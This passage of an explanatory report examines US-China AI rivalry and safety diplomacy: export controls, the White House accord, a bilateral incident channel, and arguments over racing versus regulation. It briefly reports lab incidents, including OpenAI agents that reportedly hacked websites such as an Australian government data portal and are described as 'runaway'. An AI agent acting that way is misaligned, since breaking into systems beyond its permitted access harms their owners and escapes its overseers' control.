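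American policy gives some support to both. In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue, which suggests that the government did not think the chip too dangerous for China. But Trump withheld Nvidia's newest chips, and Bessent said a year later that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

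Beijing's complaint that the United States is "overstretching" national security is a judgement rather than a fact. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, an American company, as a supply chain risk would be a good example of overstretching. But China stretches the concept at least as far, since it treats criticism of the Party as a threat to the state.

The complaint about "small clubs" fits Pax Silica, the American alliance on chip supplies, which is meant to counter China. The complaint is weaker when it treats any agreement among American allies as bloc-building. By that standard, China's own organization in Shanghai, which the United States hasn't joined, would be hard to defend.

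There is some evidence for a smear campaign. People's Daily Online cites the American journalist Taylor Lorenz, who reported that a group called Build American AI had hired a marketing firm to pay influencers to praise American AI and portray China's as a threat to jobs, privacy and children. Build American AI is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI and whose backers include OpenAI's president. This shows that some of the alarm about Chinese AI is paid for, but not that the rest is, and CAISI's test results don't depend on the influencer campaign.

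In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to an international scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel writes reports and can't regulate anyone, so it seems unlikely to slow American companies. But a country can reject a UN panel and still test its models carefully, and China gave up nothing by voting for a panel that can't enter its laboratories.

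The incidents at American laboratories would be Beijing's best evidence for arguing that American AI is dangerous, because they involve loss of control. The companies have admitted much of what happened. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Chinese laboratories have reported nothing comparable. Their models may be safer or less capable, or the laboratories may be hiding their accidents. Companies and governments have less reason to admit problems when rivals use every admission as proof of recklessness.

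### The autumn of 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. He also described the race as one between democratic and authoritarian regimes, according to The Straits Times' *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*. Two days later Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Because Amodei's appeal for joint restraint also presented the other side as the danger, Guo could respond to the accusation without saying whether China would slow down too.

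Days later, the two governments held their first AI dialogue even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. After receiving Xi in Washington later that month, Trump explained his refusal by saying that the United States led China and was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred name for AI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce these promises in court. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new federal "Super Intelligence Force". The accord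 could make AI safer, because an auditor might catch dangers that a company would rather ignore. But its reported terms include no limit on how fast the companies may develop AI, and on the day of the signing Trump vowed never to "stifle" the technology.

### What the two governments put in writing

| Understanding | Published text? | Limit on the pace of development? |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, September | Yes, by both governments | None |
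| A channel for reporting AI incidents, September | Yes, by both governments | None |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November | No | None |
| "Joint guardrails", November | No | Unknown |

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version of the September texts, which lists the dialogue and the channel together as the seventh item. The White House used much the same words but wrote "super intelligence" throughout and said that both leaders had agreed to the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the Chinese ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording".

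Both governments left open what counts as an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. That definition could cover a stolen model or a rogue agent in a power grid, but neither government has published a list of incidents or said who would receive the alerts. Bessent described the channel on 10 November but did not say whether it was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

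The attack by OpenAI's runaway agents showed why a working line of communication between the two governments would be useful. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how either government would convince the other that a similar attack was not deliberate.

The two governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Kratsios wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Guo said that the United Nations should remain the main channel, with talks with Washington running alongside it. He added that China had always taken part responsibly in AI governance (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)). Wang Yi was more even-handed in October, saying that both countries had "the capability and the responsibility" to govern AI well (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat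 calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)).

The Shenzhen meeting added little in writing. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day, but did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", but not if these would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". No written statement from the talks mentioned the military understanding that Bessent described, VOA reported. Bessent said that the understanding had nothing to do with competition and that the United States had to stay ahead.

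That same week, the United States did adopt a measure to slow AI development by restricting China's access to chips. The new restrictions took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, said in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington seemed to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. The Soviet ambassador saw a similar aim in Eisenhower's proposal to stop making fissile material.

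Some American officials have tried to answer Beijing's suspicions. In early December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, denied that the United States was "pursuing the strangulation of China", though he insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. The two militaries had promised in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Progress has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). If militaries with years of practice in talking to each other struggle to finish a text on avoiding accidents, a text on AI will probably take longer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

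### Does blame win public support for racing?

The evidence is thin. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults, who all read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. One group then read an argument for staying ahead of China, another read a warning about the dangers of a race, a third read an appeal to common humanity, and a fourth read nothing more. Everyone then rated two statements, one in favor of investing more in military AI even if this worsened the race, and one in favor of cooperating with China even if the United States lost some of its advantage.

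Participants who had read the warning agreed more with cooperating than with investing. In the other groups, including the one that read the nationalist argument for staying ahead, people agreed about equally with both. That argument therefore had no clear effect, but all participants had already been told about the AI race, and the experiment couldn't show how that affected their answers. It also didn't test the claim that China is careless with AI.

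In 2024, Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek published parallel experiments on the Chinese and American publics. They found signs in both countries of the security dilemma, in which people see the other side's defensive measures as threats. Asking participants to consider the other side's point of view sometimes backfired. The experiments weren't about AI, but they suggest that both publics would be receptive to accusations against the other country.

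In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred speed. Politicians who say that competition with China rules out regulation can't claim that the public has asked them to put speed first.

### Mutually assured deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for governments' belief that they must give up safety oversight to stay ahead of their rivals. He argues that in both the United States and China this belief limits what regulators attempt at home and reduces international agreements to "toothless declarations of principle". Each government can still call itself responsible, because it has postponed the constraints until its rival is no longer a threat.

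Abiri accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation serves it. For that, three things would have to be true:

- a lead gained by hurrying would have to last
- regulation would have to slow companies down a good deal
- getting ahead without safeguards would have to make the country safer

He disputes the first point by citing the gap between American and Chinese models, which shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. On the second, he argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create Tesla and BYD. On the third, he thinks deregulation spreads tools for disinformation and biological weapons, and in the long run leads states to deploy systems they can't control.

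His first argument gets unexpected support from Anthropic and Kratsios, who say Chinese companies can copy much of an American model by asking it millions of questions. If they are right, a lead gained by cutting safety work won't last long. But the figures he cites come from a ranking in which people compare chatbots' answers, and models that chat equally well may differ on harder tasks. In CAISI's 2025 tests, the gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. His second argument relies heavily on research into environmental rules. Car makers usually have years to adapt to a new standard, whereas a few months' delay could matter much more to an AI company.

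Defenders of racing can also reply that some of the charges against China are true. American voters and courts can't restrain a Chinese laboratory, and China's rules don't cover a model that a company uses only internally. If the United States slowed down alone, it might have weaker defences against Chinese hackers and less say over how other countries use AI. In the earlier example, a state that correctly estimated its rival's risk at 20% would be safer if it hurried. Chinese officials could make the same reply and cite the American incidents.

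This reply is a stronger argument against a pause than against oversight. Testing a model before release or reporting an accident to a regulator may take a company days or weeks, and a country with a real lead can keep its lead despite that delay. Bessent has said both that the United States is ahead and that it must stay ahead, but if it is ahead, the need to stay there doesn't justify skipping a test.

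The example also leaves out a third choice, making the rival safer. If the two countries shared their methods for testing advanced models and this lowered *r* from 20% to 8%, a careful state would face a total risk of 5% and a hurrying one 5.6%. Both are lower than the 8% that racing alone could achieve. Bessent said in New York that he expected the dialogue to include such an exchange. Neither government has published any sign that it has taken place.
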